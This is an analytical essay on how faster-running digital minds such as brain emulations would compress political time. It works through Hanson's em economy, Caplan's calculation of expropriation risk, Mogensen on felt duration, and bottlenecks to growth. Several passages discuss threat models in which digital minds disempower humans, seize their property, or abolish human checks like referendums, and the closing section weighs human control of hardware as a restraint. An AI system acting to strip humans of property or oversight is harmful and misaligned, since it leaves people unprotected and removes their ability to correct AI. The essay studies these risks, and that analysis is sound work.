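# Subjective speed-up of digital minds and the compression of political time

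## What it means for digital minds to run faster than humans

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware, whether or not it is conscious. The kind described in most detail is the brain emulation, a computer model that copies the structure of a particular human brain closely enough to have that person's memories, skills and habits. The economist Robin Hanson (2016) calls this an "em" in *The Age of Em*. Nobody has built one. Other digital minds might be developed from present AI systems without copying any individual's brain. Some writers use the term more narrowly. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* applies it only to AI systems for which the evidence that they matter morally is strong enough to justify some precautionary care.

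Forecasts of when such minds might arrive vary widely, and most concern minds with subjective experience, a stricter test than running on a computer. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, cites an earlier poll of 838 members of the public, whose median estimate was a 30% chance that AI systems would have subjective experience by 2034 and a 60% chance by 2100. The experts thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

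A human brain's speed is limited by its cells, but a program can run through the same steps sooner on faster hardware. The speed-up factor, *s*, is the number of years of thought a digital mind completes in one calendar year, with a human at 1. Subjective time is calendar time multiplied by *s*. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) uses the same product to define how long an experience lasts for a digital mind.

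| Calendar time | *s* = 10 | *s* = 1,000 | *s* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 days | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 1,000 years | 1 million years |
| 50 years | 500 years | 50,000 years | 50 million years |

A term of office that lasts four subjective years takes about 35 hours of calendar time at *s* = 1,000 and about two minutes at *s* = 1,000,000. If a human takes one minute to answer a question, a mind at *s* = 1,000 experiences a wait of nearly 17 hours.

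### Where the large factors come from

The usual argument for very large values of *s* compares computer hardware with neurons. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that computer clocks tick billions of times a second, millions of times more often than human neurons fire, and that signals can travel faster through circuits than along nerves. They conclude that digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably think at least thousands of times faster than humans, and perhaps millions, given enough hardware. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* asks how a legal system would cope with persons who think about ten million times faster than a human brain.

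The ratio of component speeds is weak evidence of how much faster a whole digital mind would run. One clock tick does far less than one firing of a neuron, and a computer may need a great many ticks to reproduce what a brain does in a single step. The remaining speed advantage depends on how much of that work the hardware can do in parallel. This is presumably why Shulman and Bostrom write "millions" when comparing components but only "at least thousands" when comparing minds.

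Hanson's typical em runs at about 1,000 times human speed (he calls it a kilo-em). Hardware would allow much faster ems at a higher price, since he thinks the cost of running an em rises roughly in proportion to its speed up to about a million times human speed. Speeds in the middle of the range are typical because they suit an em's surroundings better. Ems much slower than a kilo-em see their jobs change before their careers end. Hanson gives an em a useful career of perhaps a subjective century, which at *s* = 1,000 takes 36 calendar days, not much longer than his economy takes to double in size. At *s* = 100, the same career would take a calendar year, and the economy would double a dozen times during it.

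Signal delays make it hard for very fast ems (brain emulations) to talk to one another over long distances. Hanson estimates that kilo-ems, which run at a thousand times human speed, can meet comfortably in virtual reality only within about 15 kilometres. Light covers that distance and back in a tenth of a millisecond, which a kilo-em experiences as a tenth of a second, about the delay at which conversation starts to feel slow. At *s* = 1,000,000, the radius shrinks to 15 metres. A society of minds at that speed would have to fit inside a building, or its members would face long waits when communicating.

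The figure of "about a thousand" comes from a model of how an em economy would work, and "perhaps millions" comes from a comparison of parts, so neither is a measurement. A thousand is the more useful working figure because it comes with some account of how minds at that speed would deal with each other.

### Hanson's em scenario

Hanson's book gives the most detailed picture of a society of fast minds. He assumes that emulations ("ems") have become cheap to make, that markets are competitive and that regulation is light, and uses standard economics and other sciences to work out what would follow. Employers train an em for a job and copy it as often as they need. Most workers are copies of a small number of very productive people, whom Hanson calls "the best few hundred humans" in an interview with Klein (2016), *Q&A With Robin Hanson*. Many are "spurs", copies that exist for a few hours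 to do one task and then end or retire. Because copies are easy to make, wages fall until they barely cover the cost of the hardware.

In Hanson's scenario, the em economy doubles in less than a month. He bases this estimate on the time factories now take to produce their own mass in goods, and on how growth sped up when farming replaced foraging and when industry replaced farming. Humans can no longer earn wages, so they live on what they own. Their share of total wealth falls, but the amount they own rises fast. Hanson compares them to today's retirees, whom other people rarely kill or rob. Bostrom and Shulman's expropriation argument questions whether that comparison would hold through many digital generations of upheaval. The era lasts a year or two, and Hanson does not claim to know what follows. At the typical em speed, two calendar years are 2,000 years of thought, or twenty full careers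 in a row.

Hanson assumed that when brain emulations ("ems") arrived, AI built by other means would be less than halfway to human abilities. That now looks wrong. Language models have advanced much faster than brain emulation since 2016, so the first fast minds may well not be ems. If they aren't, they may not have the human habits and loyalties he expected, but his points about speed and copying apply to any mind that runs as a program.

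### Faster minds and more minds

Hanson's ems are both fast and numerous, and these two properties are easy to confuse. Serial speed is how quickly one mind completes a chain of thoughts that each depend on the one before. Parallel copies are additional minds working at the same time. Bostrom and Shulman count speed and copies separately when they ask how much conscious experience a system has. A thousand copies at human speed and a single mind at *s* = 1,000 both complete a thousand years of thought in a calendar year.

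Running many copies of a mind is politically very different from running one mind faster. A thousand copies running for a year can cast a thousand votes or draft a thousand bills, but none of them has lived through more than a year. If a court has to hear an appeal before a legislature can respond to it, extra copies of the judge do little to speed up the response. A fast mind can go through the whole sequence repeatedly.

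OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast* gives a small example from the company's own research staff, who commonly start a batch of experiments overnight and read the results in the morning. Even a batch as large as the hardware allows yields only one round of learning a day. With a faster model, OpenAI expects to fit several rounds into a working day.

### What language models do in 2026

Present language models already resemble ems in how they can be copied. A company can run one model in as many simultaneous conversations as its hardware allows, and every copy starts out the same. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a leading report on the brain's computing needs, estimates that training the model Grok 3 used about as much computation as 10,000 years of human experience, according to *Why digital minds could be a big deal*. Many chips did that work in parallel, so the figure is weak evidence about the length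 of any one train of thought.

Serial speed is harder to interpret. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and must finish each one before starting the next. According to the chip maker Cerebras, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is too large for one of its chips, so each token requires a full pass through a chain of chips, up to 750 times a second. Ordinary service is much slower. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 tokens a second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with a fast mode at about 2.5 times that, and *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* gives 78.1 for the Chinese model in its title. The highest figures are close to 1,000. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* claims more than 1,000 for a smaller coding model, and VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model* (2026) reports 981 for the much larger Kimi K2.6, a figure that the benchmarking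 firm Artificial Analysis verified.

A person speaks at roughly 150 words a minute, or a little over three tokens a second. If writing speed were thinking speed, current models would have an *s* somewhere between 15 and 300. There are several reasons to doubt that estimate.

Much of the text a model generates is intermediate reasoning, which a person would do silently. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* reports that the model at its highest effort setting takes 23 seconds to produce the first token of an answer and an average of 25.5 minutes to complete each task in the firm's test suite. A fairer comparison would use the time a model and a skilled human each take to finish the same piece of work, and that ratio varies enormously from task to task.

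Work also includes steps, such as running a program or waiting for a file, that faster text does not shorten. Cerebras (2026) says its service produces text up to 14 times faster than the standard one. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* describes the company's own test on office tasks, in which the whole job went only 5.6 times faster. If the text was produced the full 14 times faster, other steps took about 12% of the original time, and even instant text would have made the job less than nine times faster. These are a vendor's numbers for its own product, so the real gain may be smaller.

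Claude Opus 5 can hold a million tokens in its working memory. At its ordinary speed it would fill that space with its own writing in a little over five hours, and at 750 tokens a second in 22 minutes. After that, the system has to drop some of the text or condense it into notes. The model's parameters do not normally change in use either, so a conversation does not affect the next one unless somebody stores it or trains the model on it. A human of forty acts on what happened to her at thirty. A model that writes a year's worth of speech in a day has not built up a year of experience in that sense, and a society's values would change through this kind of accumulated experience.

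### Whether felt duration matters

Shulman and Bostrom hold that the well-being a longer life brings should be measured in subjective time. On that view, a happy mind at *s* = 1,000 gains a thousand years of good life from each calendar year. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen doubts this view in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025). He accepts that an emulation might have many lifetimes of experience in a few hours, but denies that a pain of a given intensity and clock length is worse merely because it feels longer.

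Mogensen asks what the feeling of duration consists in. It can't be a belief about elapsed time, since someone who has six minutes of pain and believes it was five is no better off. One theory explains the feeling by the pace of thought. On this view, time seems to slow down in a car crash because the driver's thoughts race ahead of events outside. But a pain does not seem worse just because other thoughts move faster alongside it. Another theory holds that experience comes in separate frames, like film, and that more frames make a longer experience. Mogensen sees no reason why dividing the same pain into more frames should make it worse, and a mind with continuous experience would have no frames to count.

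More frames could increase the harm if people were briefly unconscious between them and a faster frame rate filled in the gaps. The added harm would then come from more clock time spent in pain. If each moment of pain lasts *x* milliseconds and each gap *y*, closing the gaps multiplies the pain by at most 1 + *y*/*x*, which is 2 when *x* and *y* are equal. A factor of a million would require people to be unconscious for nearly all of their waking lives.

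The best-known argument on the other side involves replaying a complete recording of a woman's brain activity on computers at different speeds. Every replay feels the same from the inside, so each is supposed to contain the same amount of good and bad. Mogensen replies that calling two replays indistinguishable requires a way of matching their moments. The replays differ if their moments are matched by clock time, and matching them by subjective time assumes the conclusion. If any matching is allowed, a uniform pain lasting one second can be paired point by point with the same pain lasting two, so the two would count as equally bad even though the longer one is clearly worse.

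This works well for a featureless pain. But a whole life is structured by memories and plans, and a defender could say that the order of the computation fixes the proper match. Mogensen replies that abstract models of computation leave out time, and that a theory of consciousness should not. Both sides rely mostly on intuition here, and he presents his conclusion as a challenge to produce a better theory of felt duration, without claiming to have shown that none exists.

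### Political time

The political effects of speed-up depend on how many thoughts, exchanges and decisions fit into a calendar year, not on what digital minds experience. A bill becomes law when enough legislators vote for it, however long the debate felt to them and even if they felt nothing. Suppose a change in the law takes *n* rounds of argument and voting, each lasting a subjective time *t*. If everyone involved runs at *s* times human speed and no step waits for anything slower, the change takes *nt*/*s* of calendar time. A reform that would take a human parliament two years would take less than 18 hours at *s* = 1,000. These conditions are demanding, since a single human vote or fixed waiting period is enough to break them.

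Political time is time counted by elections, successions, amendments and revolutions. Human societies have rarely needed to distinguish it from calendar time, because the people who made decisions aged at the same rate as the people who relied on them. In a society shared with fast digital minds, political time could pass faster than calendar time, and the laws, rights and customs that protect humans' lives, property and political standing would be the most exposed. A woman of thirty who lives on her investments needs those norms to hold for another fifty years. At *s* = 1,000, digital minds would go through 50,000 years of argument and decision in that time, about twelve times the period since the oldest surviving law code. It is an open question whether a norm meant to last her lifetime has to survive only her fifty years or all 50,000 of theirs.

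## The view that upheavals keep pace with the digital clock

On the most pessimistic view, a norm that protects a human for fifty calendar years at *s* = 1,000 has to last through 50,000 subjective years of the digital society around her. Bostrom and Shulman argue that if wars, revolutions and forcible seizures of property keep happening at their historical intervals, but measured in digital minds' subjective time, a human with a normal lifespan would have to live through an implausible number of upheavals. They conclude that human security requires "ultra-stable peace and socioeconomic protections".

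Suppose, as a rough example, that a society has one upheaval per century of its own time. If it runs at human speed, a human who lives to eighty can expect to see about one. If it runs 1,000 times faster (*s* = 1,000), she would see ten a year, or 500 in fifty years. Most of them might have nothing to do with humans. But even if her savings had a 99% chance of surviving each one intact, the chance that they would survive all 500 is under 1%.

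Bostrom and Shulman propose, "very tentatively", that humans would need much stronger protection if the historical rate of upheavals carried over to digital minds. They do not claim that it will carry over, and anyone who thinks it will needs a further argument.

### Why political events might speed up with thought

Planning a coup or a revolution is mostly thinking and talking. People come to resent their rulers, look for allies, work out who would join them and decide when to act. Digital minds doing all of this among themselves could finish in hours what takes human plotters years. A peace settlement may hold partly because the people in charge remember the war, and that memory would fade faster too. If ems ran a thousand times faster than humans and had careers of a subjective century, everyone in charge when the fighting stopped would have retired a little over five weeks later.

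In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman explains that coups are rare in democracies because rival factions expect to do better by keeping to the rules, election losers expect decent treatment, and democracies cultivate civilian control of the military. He worries that AI could suddenly replace many of the people whose loyalty now protects the system. The factions' expectations can also change, and factions that think fast could revise theirs many times in a calendar year.

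Shulman suggests calling elections more often if technological change speeds up tenfold or a hundredfold. At a hundredfold, a four-year term would have to shrink to about two weeks to span the same amount of change. His suggestion is about the pace of technology, though, and a society could have fast minds without equally fast technological change.

The historical rate might even be too low for digital societies. Bostrom and Shulman point out that conquest could be more profitable. An army that massacres a human population destroys the economy it might have taken, but an attacker who hacks or replaces a population of digital minds can keep the hardware and everything it produces. Hanson is less sure whether ems would have more wars. He thinks their poverty makes war more likely and their greater subjective age makes it less likely, and that their big cities suggest fewer small wars but more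 big ones.

### Caplan's calculation

Hanson gives several reasons for comparing humans in his scenario to retirees. Ems who seized human wealth would endanger the legal, financial and political systems that they too relied on. Many would have social ties to humans, and retired ems would be vulnerable in similar ways. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, because workers today expect to retire but no em expects to become human. Humans' protection depends on ems and humans sharing the same or closely connected institutions, and he recommends mixing the two.

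The economist Bryan Caplan reviewed the book on Econlib in 2016. His objection applies even if Hanson's reasons hold almost all of the time. He argues that because ems live through millennia in one human year, a 0.5% chance that each generation of ems expropriates humanity becomes a chance of around 40% per human year.

Caplan gives the result without the working, which is short. Let *p* be the chance that one generation of ems expropriates humans. The chance that it does not is 1 − *p*. If every generation runs the same risk regardless of what earlier ones did, the chance that *N* generations in a row leave humans alone is (1 − *p*)^*N*. A society at speed *s* gets through *sT* subjective years in *T* calendar years, and that makes *sT*/*g* generations if each lasts *g* subjective years. The chance *P* of at least one expropriation is therefore

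*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*sT*/*g*)

If *p* is 0.5%, *P* reaches 39% after 100 generations, so Caplan's 40% requires about 100 generations in a calendar year. He does not say how long an em generation lasts, but *s* = 2,500 and generations of 25 subjective years would fit his "millennia". At that generation length, Hanson's typical em, with *s* = 1,000, would go through 40 generations a year, giving a *P* of about 18%.

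That is less than half of Caplan's figure, but it makes little difference over a human lifetime. The table keeps *g* at 25 subjective years.

| Speed-up factor *s* | Generations in 50 calendar years | Chance of expropriation in 1 year if *p* = 0.5% | Chance in 50 years if *p* = 0.5% | *p* needed for a 90% chance of no expropriation in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.02% | 1% | 5.1% |
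| 10 | 20 | 0.2% | 9.5% | 0.53% |
| 100 | 200 | 2% | 63% | 0.053% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 18% | 99.996% | 0.0053% |

At human speed, a 0.5% risk per generation is very good security, better than most property owners in history had. At *s* = 10 the risk is still tolerable. At *s* = 1,000 the chance that humans keep their property for fifty years is about 1 in 23,000. If a generation lasts a subjective century, the length of a whole em career, the first-year risk at that speed falls to 5%, but the risk over fifty years is still 92%.

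The last column quantifies "ultra-stable". For a 90% chance of getting through fifty calendar years, (1 − *p*)^2,000 must equal 0.9, so *p* can be no more than about 0.005% per generation, roughly a hundredth of the risk Caplan supposed. That is one expropriation in about 19,000 generations, or 475,000 subjective years, which is longer than our species has existed. No human institution has a track record that could demonstrate so low a rate, so humans would have to trust the design of the protections without nearly enough experience to check them.

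### Whether half a percent is a fair guess

Caplan offers 0.5% as a deliberately modest assumption and cites no evidence for it. In a society with one upheaval a century, or a quarter of an upheaval per 25-year generation, a *p* of 0.5% means that one upheaval in fifty ends with ems taking human property. That does not seem high, given how often revolutionaries have targeted the wealth of a small rich class.

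In an assessment on Econlib, Caplan notes that humans in Hanson's scenario would hold most of the wealth while contributing nothing to the economy, and that ems would vastly outnumber them. He expects the risk of violent conflict to rise with time. The first ems remember being human and may have human friends, but within a few generations their successors would develop a separate identity and social network. He thinks these are the conditions for ugly, possibly genocidal, conflict between groups.

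*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), an essay on whether humans could stay in charge simply by owning everything, compares them to the landed aristocracies that dominated most societies until the Industrial Revolution and lost that position within 100 to 200 years. At *s* = 1,000, the same history would take between five and eleven weeks. Landed aristocracies had been dominant for most of recorded history, perhaps 5,000 years or 200 generations, and one ending in 200 generations happens to match Caplan's 0.5%. But a single case is very weak evidence for a rate. Losing dominance is also milder than losing everything, and industrialisation involved a great deal of building that faster thought alone might not have sped up.

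Caplan does not expect ems to expropriate anyone. He thinks employers would copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint, and that ems selected for docility would pose no serious threat even in the long run. His calculation applies to Hanson's picture, in which ems keep ordinary human psychology. Hanson replies that workers have varied a lot in how much they submit to their employers, so ems could be somewhat more submissive than people today and still be similar enough for history to be a guide.

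Docility would lower *p*, but for a human with fifty years to live at *s* = 1,000, it would still have to bring *p* down to 0.005%. It also matters whom the ems obey, because a workforce that never rebels could still carry out an expropriation for someone else. Shulman agrees with his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that automated forces that just follow orders are dangerous if the orders all come from one general, and he wants military AIs to refuse illegal commands.

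### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that Caplan had taken him to be offering more reassurance than he could. He had called it only "a reasonable hope" that humans would become the retirees of the em world. He expects the em era to last a year or two, and says he can offer few guarantees about what follows, even if humans survive it. Caplan responded on Econlib, "Never mind 'guarantees'", and asked whether his own argument was wrong and, if so, why.

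With *s* at 1,000 and 25-year generations, Caplan's own *p* gives a 33% chance of expropriation in two calendar years. Hanson's reply does not dispute the arithmetic, and over such a short period he hardly needs to, because a two-in-three chance of keeping one's property might reasonably count as a hope. But it is little use to a woman of thirty who has to live on her investments until she is eighty.

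Caplan also overstates his case when he says in his rejoinder that biological humans are "likely to be wiped out" after one year of the em era. His 40% is less than an even chance, and it was a chance of expropriation, which people can survive. At 100 generations a year, expropriation becomes more likely than not after about 17 months.

Hanson had already accepted much of this point in his book. An old em that can no longer compete for work can retire very cheaply by running slowly, but he notes that instabilities in em civilisation limit how long a slow retiree can expect to live, just as they do for naturally slow humans. An em retired to a thousandth of human speed would experience one year while a society at *s* = 1,000 experienced a million. Even if its hardware stayed sound, it would depend on somebody honouring its contract for all that time.

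This gives humans some possible allies. Ems who plan to retire to slower speeds need property rights that last a very long time by the standards of working ems, and until they retire, they have a vote or an income to defend those rights with. If enough of them think that far ahead, *p* could be well below 0.5%. But it would have to stay that low through thousands of generations of ems who had never promised to respect those rights.

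### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats the risk in each generation as independent, but Caplan's 0.5% could instead reflect uncertainty about what kind of society ems will form. Suppose there is a 5% chance that em society is hostile to humans, with a 10% risk of expropriation in every generation, and a 95% chance that it is permanently safe. The risk in the first generation is again 0.5%, but the total risk over 2,000 generations is only 5%, because a safe society stays safe. Much of the disagreement is about whether the danger arises anew in each generation or is settled once, near the start. Bostrom and Shulman's proposal amounts to deliberately trying to make the society permanently safe, perhaps by having AIs enforce permanent treaties.

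Another assumption is that *p* stays constant, meaning that the hazard, the chance per unit of time that a surviving institution will end, does not depend on the institution's age. If the risk instead started at 0.5% and fell in inverse proportion to age, to 0.25% in the second generation and 0.17% in the third, the total over 2,000 generations would be about 4%. Caplan expects the risk to rise. If it started at 0.5% and rose by 0.1 percentage points with each generation, the chance of expropriation in the first calendar year at *s* = 1,000 would be 63%, compared with 18% under a constant risk. So even a modest trend in either direction matters more than whether the starting risk is 0.5% or 1%.

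The most important assumption is that generations pass in subjective time. Speed enters the formula only through *sT*, the number of subjective years, so a society at *s* = 1,000 goes through political generations a thousand times faster than its human members do. If upheavals depend mainly on things that take calendar time, such as building weapons and factories or winning over human voters, then *s* should drop out of the exponent. A 0.5% risk per generation would then leave humans with about a 1% chance of expropriation in fifty years. If the politics of a society at *s* = 1,000 moved only ten times faster than ours, the risk over the same period would be 9.5%.

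## The view that economic growth and physical bottlenecks set the pace

Caplan counts generations in subjective time, so his estimate of the risk to humans rises with the speed of thought. Hanson's account of cultural change implies a lower risk, because he ties culture to economic growth and thinks faster minds would do little to speed up that growth. Other writers expect much less acceleration of any kind, arguing that construction, energy supply, experiments, courts and the need for human consent would slow a digital society however fast its members thought.

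### Cultural change that follows the economy

On Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that our descendants would probably have values very unlike ours even if nobody built an AI. He writes that humans are culturally plastic, and that over the last 100,000 years their cultures have changed at rates "roughly tracking" technological and economic change. He expects this change to become more than fifty times faster in the next century or so. If a decade then brings as much cultural change as a thousand years would at current rates, he says, older minds' hopes of retiring on their investments are "far from assured."

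The link to growth fits Hanson's view that new habits and attitudes come less from moral progress, and more from people adapting to new situations, than most people think. On this account, a mind that thinks a thousand times faster in unchanged circumstances has no more to adapt to than a slower one.

Faster thinking would not change the circumstances much either. Hanson calls it a myth that fast ems would greatly increase growth. Since an em's cost is roughly proportional to its speed, the money that pays for one em at *s* = 1,000 could instead pay for a thousand at human speed, which would do about as much work. He still expects the em economy to grow quickly, mainly because factories can make workers as fast as they make other capital, but also because competition is stronger and computers matter more. In *Economic growth given machine intelligence*, Hanson (2001) used a simple model in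 which growth rises dramatically once machines start to replace workers instead of helping them.

### 180 years of change in one year

The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, and Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show that an em economy might double every month. A calendar year would then contain 12 doublings, which take 12 × 15 = 180 years at today's rate. Humans would live through 180 years of change in each calendar year if culture kept pace with growth, or 1,000 if it kept pace with the thinking of typical ems. Even 180 years is enough time for major political change, since the last 180 include the abolition of American slavery, two world wars and the communist seizures of property in Russia and China.

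At 25 years per generation, 180 years is 7.2 generations. Caplan's 0.5% risk per generation then gives 1 − 0.995^7.2, or about 3.5% a year instead of 18%. Over the two years that Hanson's em era might last, the risk is 7% instead of 33%, which makes his "reasonable hope" for human retirees seem much more plausible.

Over fifty years the same calculation gives 84%, but no economy could double every month for that long. Six hundred doublings would multiply output by about 4 × 10^180, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Growth would have to slow long before then, and if politics follows growth, the yearly risk would fall with it. Subjective time would not have to slow, because minds in a stagnant economy could keep running at *s* = 1,000 for as long as their hardware and power lasted. The two ways of counting therefore diverge more over a long human life than over one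 or two years.

A typical em would see the economy double about once in its career, whereas a human who works for forty years today sees it double nearly three times. By this measure, an em's world would change more slowly for it than ours does for us, and an em that started work with a firm respect for human property might encounter little in its career that weakened that respect.

This argument depends on how closely culture tracks economic growth. Hanson states the connection as an assumption in his post and offers no measurements. The broadest comparison covers only three cases, foraging, farming and industrial societies, and they differ in many ways besides their growth rates.

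Hanson has also looked for a link between growth and the large cycles of history. Overcoming Bias' *The Great Cycle Rule* compares the 100,000-year cycle of ice ages among foragers, the rise and fall of farming empires over two or three centuries, and the five-year business cycle of industrial societies. Each lasts roughly a quarter to a third of the time the economy of its era took to double. If the pattern continued, an economy that doubled every month would have a main cycle of about a week. Hanson says he has "no idea why" the pattern holds. The pattern is poor evidence about expropriation, since a recession is a much smaller event than the fall of an empire.

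China fits poorly with the view that upheavals come faster when the economy grows faster. Its economy grew by nearly 10% a year for three decades after 1978, doubling every seven or eight years, and one party governed throughout. Daily life and attitudes changed enormously, as Hanson would expect, but private owners had more legal protection at the end of the period than at the start.

Caplan doubts that people have changed as much as Hanson thinks. In his review on Econlib, he says Shakespeare's characters and the historians of ancient Rome make at least as much sense to him as their modern counterparts. Yet Roman law treated slaves as property. Laws can therefore change a great deal while human nature stays much the same, and a human living on her investments depends on the laws.

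### Obstacles to monthly doubling

Caplan calls the monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". Hanson noted that existing 3D printers can make about half their own parts in three days, which suggests that manufacturing equipment could copy itself within weeks or months. Caplan replies that there are "literally hundreds of bottlenecks" to such growth, including zoning, regulation, natural resources and location. If ems turned out to be bad at any crucial task, humans would have to do it at their usual pace. Caplan would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate.

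Hanson answered, in the exchange on Econlib, that one could have said the same before farming or industry. He said that obstacles delayed those eras too, but people eventually overcame them, and that his book is about what happens afterwards. Caplan replied that an economy that doubles every month has to overcome an "accelerating series of bottlenecks". Hanson is right that earlier obstacles proved temporary, but two transitions are weak evidence of how fast a third could go. Caplan puts the chance of monthly doubling, if ems exist, at no more than one in a million, but he has no calculation to support that number.

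The economist Charles Jones makes a more detailed case for bottlenecks. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises his argument, which is based on "weak links", steps that limit a whole process however good the other steps are. Today's desktop computers are about a hundred million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, as it has since 1870. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so even unlimited free software would raise output only modestly. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which he takes to be half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%, about as much as the world economy grows in four years at today's rate.

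Jones also modeled past and future automation with Christopher Tonetti. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), they attribute about half of past growth to automation. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) takes from the same work a projection that AI will make output only 4% higher by 2040. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, however, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) considers even that too slow and predicts at least 30%, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones does.

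The table converts these growth rates into years of change at today's rate, and applies Caplan's 0.5% to 25-year generations.

| Growth estimate | Doubling time | Years of change per calendar year | Chance of expropriation in 1 year | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's rate | 15 years | 1 | 0.02% | 1% |
| Double today's rate, more than Caplan expects on Econlib | about 7.5 years | 2 | 0.04% | 2% |
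| 13% a year, Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario | 5.7 years | 2.6 | 0.05% | 2.6% |
| 30% a year, the least that Bayesian Investor expects | 2.6 years | 5.7 | 0.11% | 5.5% |
| Hanson's em economy | 1 month | 180 | 3.5% | 84%, if growth could last |

Caplan's two objections to Hanson are therefore in tension. If he is right about growth, and politics follows growth, the danger he calculated almost disappears. Even under the highest forecast in the table apart from Hanson's, a human has about a 94% chance of keeping her property for fifty years.

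*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine arguments against very rapid growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. It found explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence was unwarranted. So the lower rows of the table, where the risk lies, remain possible.

### The bottleneck formula

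Growth is an indirect guide to the pace of politics. A more direct method is to ask how much of a political process could run at digital speed. Suppose the process takes one unit of time when humans do everything. Let *f* be the share of that time spent on steps that digital minds could do at their own speed. Those steps now take *f*/*s*, and the others still take 1 − *f*, so

overall speed-up = 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

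Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The same arithmetic lies behind the limited gains in Cerebras' test on office tasks.

| *f* | Speed-up at *s* = 1,000 | Speed-up at *s* = 1,000,000 | Time for a two-year reform at *s* = 1,000 | Chance of expropriation in 50 years at *s* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 year | 2% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 74 days | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 91 | 100 | 8 days | 60% |
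| 0.999 | 500 | 999 | 35 hours | 99.3% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 17.5 hours | 99.996% |

The speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − *f*). If a tenth of the process has to happen at human speed, no improvement in hardware can make the whole more than ten times faster. In the last column, which again uses Caplan's 0.5%, small differences in *f* greatly change the risk of expropriation. The risk is tolerable when slow steps take up 10% of the process, but expropriation is more likely than not when they take up 1%. Hanson's 180 years of change per year would correspond to an *f* of about 0.995.

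Nobody has measured *f* for a political process, and it could change. Digital minds could plan better and need fewer experiments, or do other work while they waited for a slow step. They might also abolish the step. For example, if a reform needs a human referendum and a digital legislature can drop that requirement, one vote could raise *f* from 0.9 to 1.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow adoption

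The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued broadly that AI will change society slowly in a 2025 essay, and again that year in a guide to AI as Normal Technology. By "normal" they mean that AI should be treated like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. Its benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, and a new capability affects society only after a long chain of events. They write that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to the systems, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design.

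Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, divides the development and spread of AI into four stages, each with speed limits: new methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. Users take time to learn what a product is good for, but this process is fairly predictable. Organisations and laws then have to change, which often takes collective action and may not happen at all. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the harm caused by the delay. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that rapidly improving models would still have to get through court cases, legal compliance, old computer systems and political opposition.

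These are good reasons to expect slow change while humans run the institutions, but they apply less well to a society of digital minds. Many of the delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe consist of people learning new habits and reorganising their organisations, and fast minds in charge of their own organisations could do both at their own speed. Narayanan and Kapoor say that parts of their framework may eventually need revision, and concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves repeatedly.

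### Politics inside the data centre

Digital minds could form an alliance just by talking, without the physical construction that a power station requires. Much of a digital society's politics would consist of its members persuading, bargaining with and judging one another, and *f* for those activities could be very close to 1 even if it was far lower for factories. Hanson expects all the copies of one original human to act together as a "clan", and thinks shifting coalitions of clans may dominate the politics of em cities. Such coalitions could form and collapse entirely within a data centre. Ideologies and the legal meaning of a word like "property" could change there too. A court case that takes humans three years would take about 26 hours at *s* = 1,000.

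Humans' vulnerability to expropriation would depend partly on what they own. Hanson suggests that they could hold real estate, stocks, bonds and patents. Seizing a house requires a person or machine to go there, but a digital legislature could cancel stocks, bonds and patents by changing the registers that record them. A woman who lives on dividends could lose her income within days of the first proposal to take it, while her appeal could move only as fast as she could read the ruling and find a lawyer.

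Bottlenecks also restrain growth much more than they restrain damage. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that weak links delay the large gains from AI but "may actually speed up the risks", because breaking a single link can do great damage. His example is a bad actor who uses AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly concede in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt AI before causing harm. An economy could therefore grow at an ordinary rate while human property quickly became less secure.

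Human control of the hardware would still slow digital politicians down. If humans own the buildings that house it and can switch it off, digital politicians have a strong reason to leave human property alone, and winning control of the power supply or the police would take calendar time. Digital politics may also depend on outside events. If Hanson is right that attitudes change mainly as people adapt to new situations, a thousand subjective years of debate in the same circumstances might change attitudes far less than a thousand years of human history did. A high *f* would then allow a digital society to change its views quickly, but the actual pace would also depend on how often its circumstances changed.

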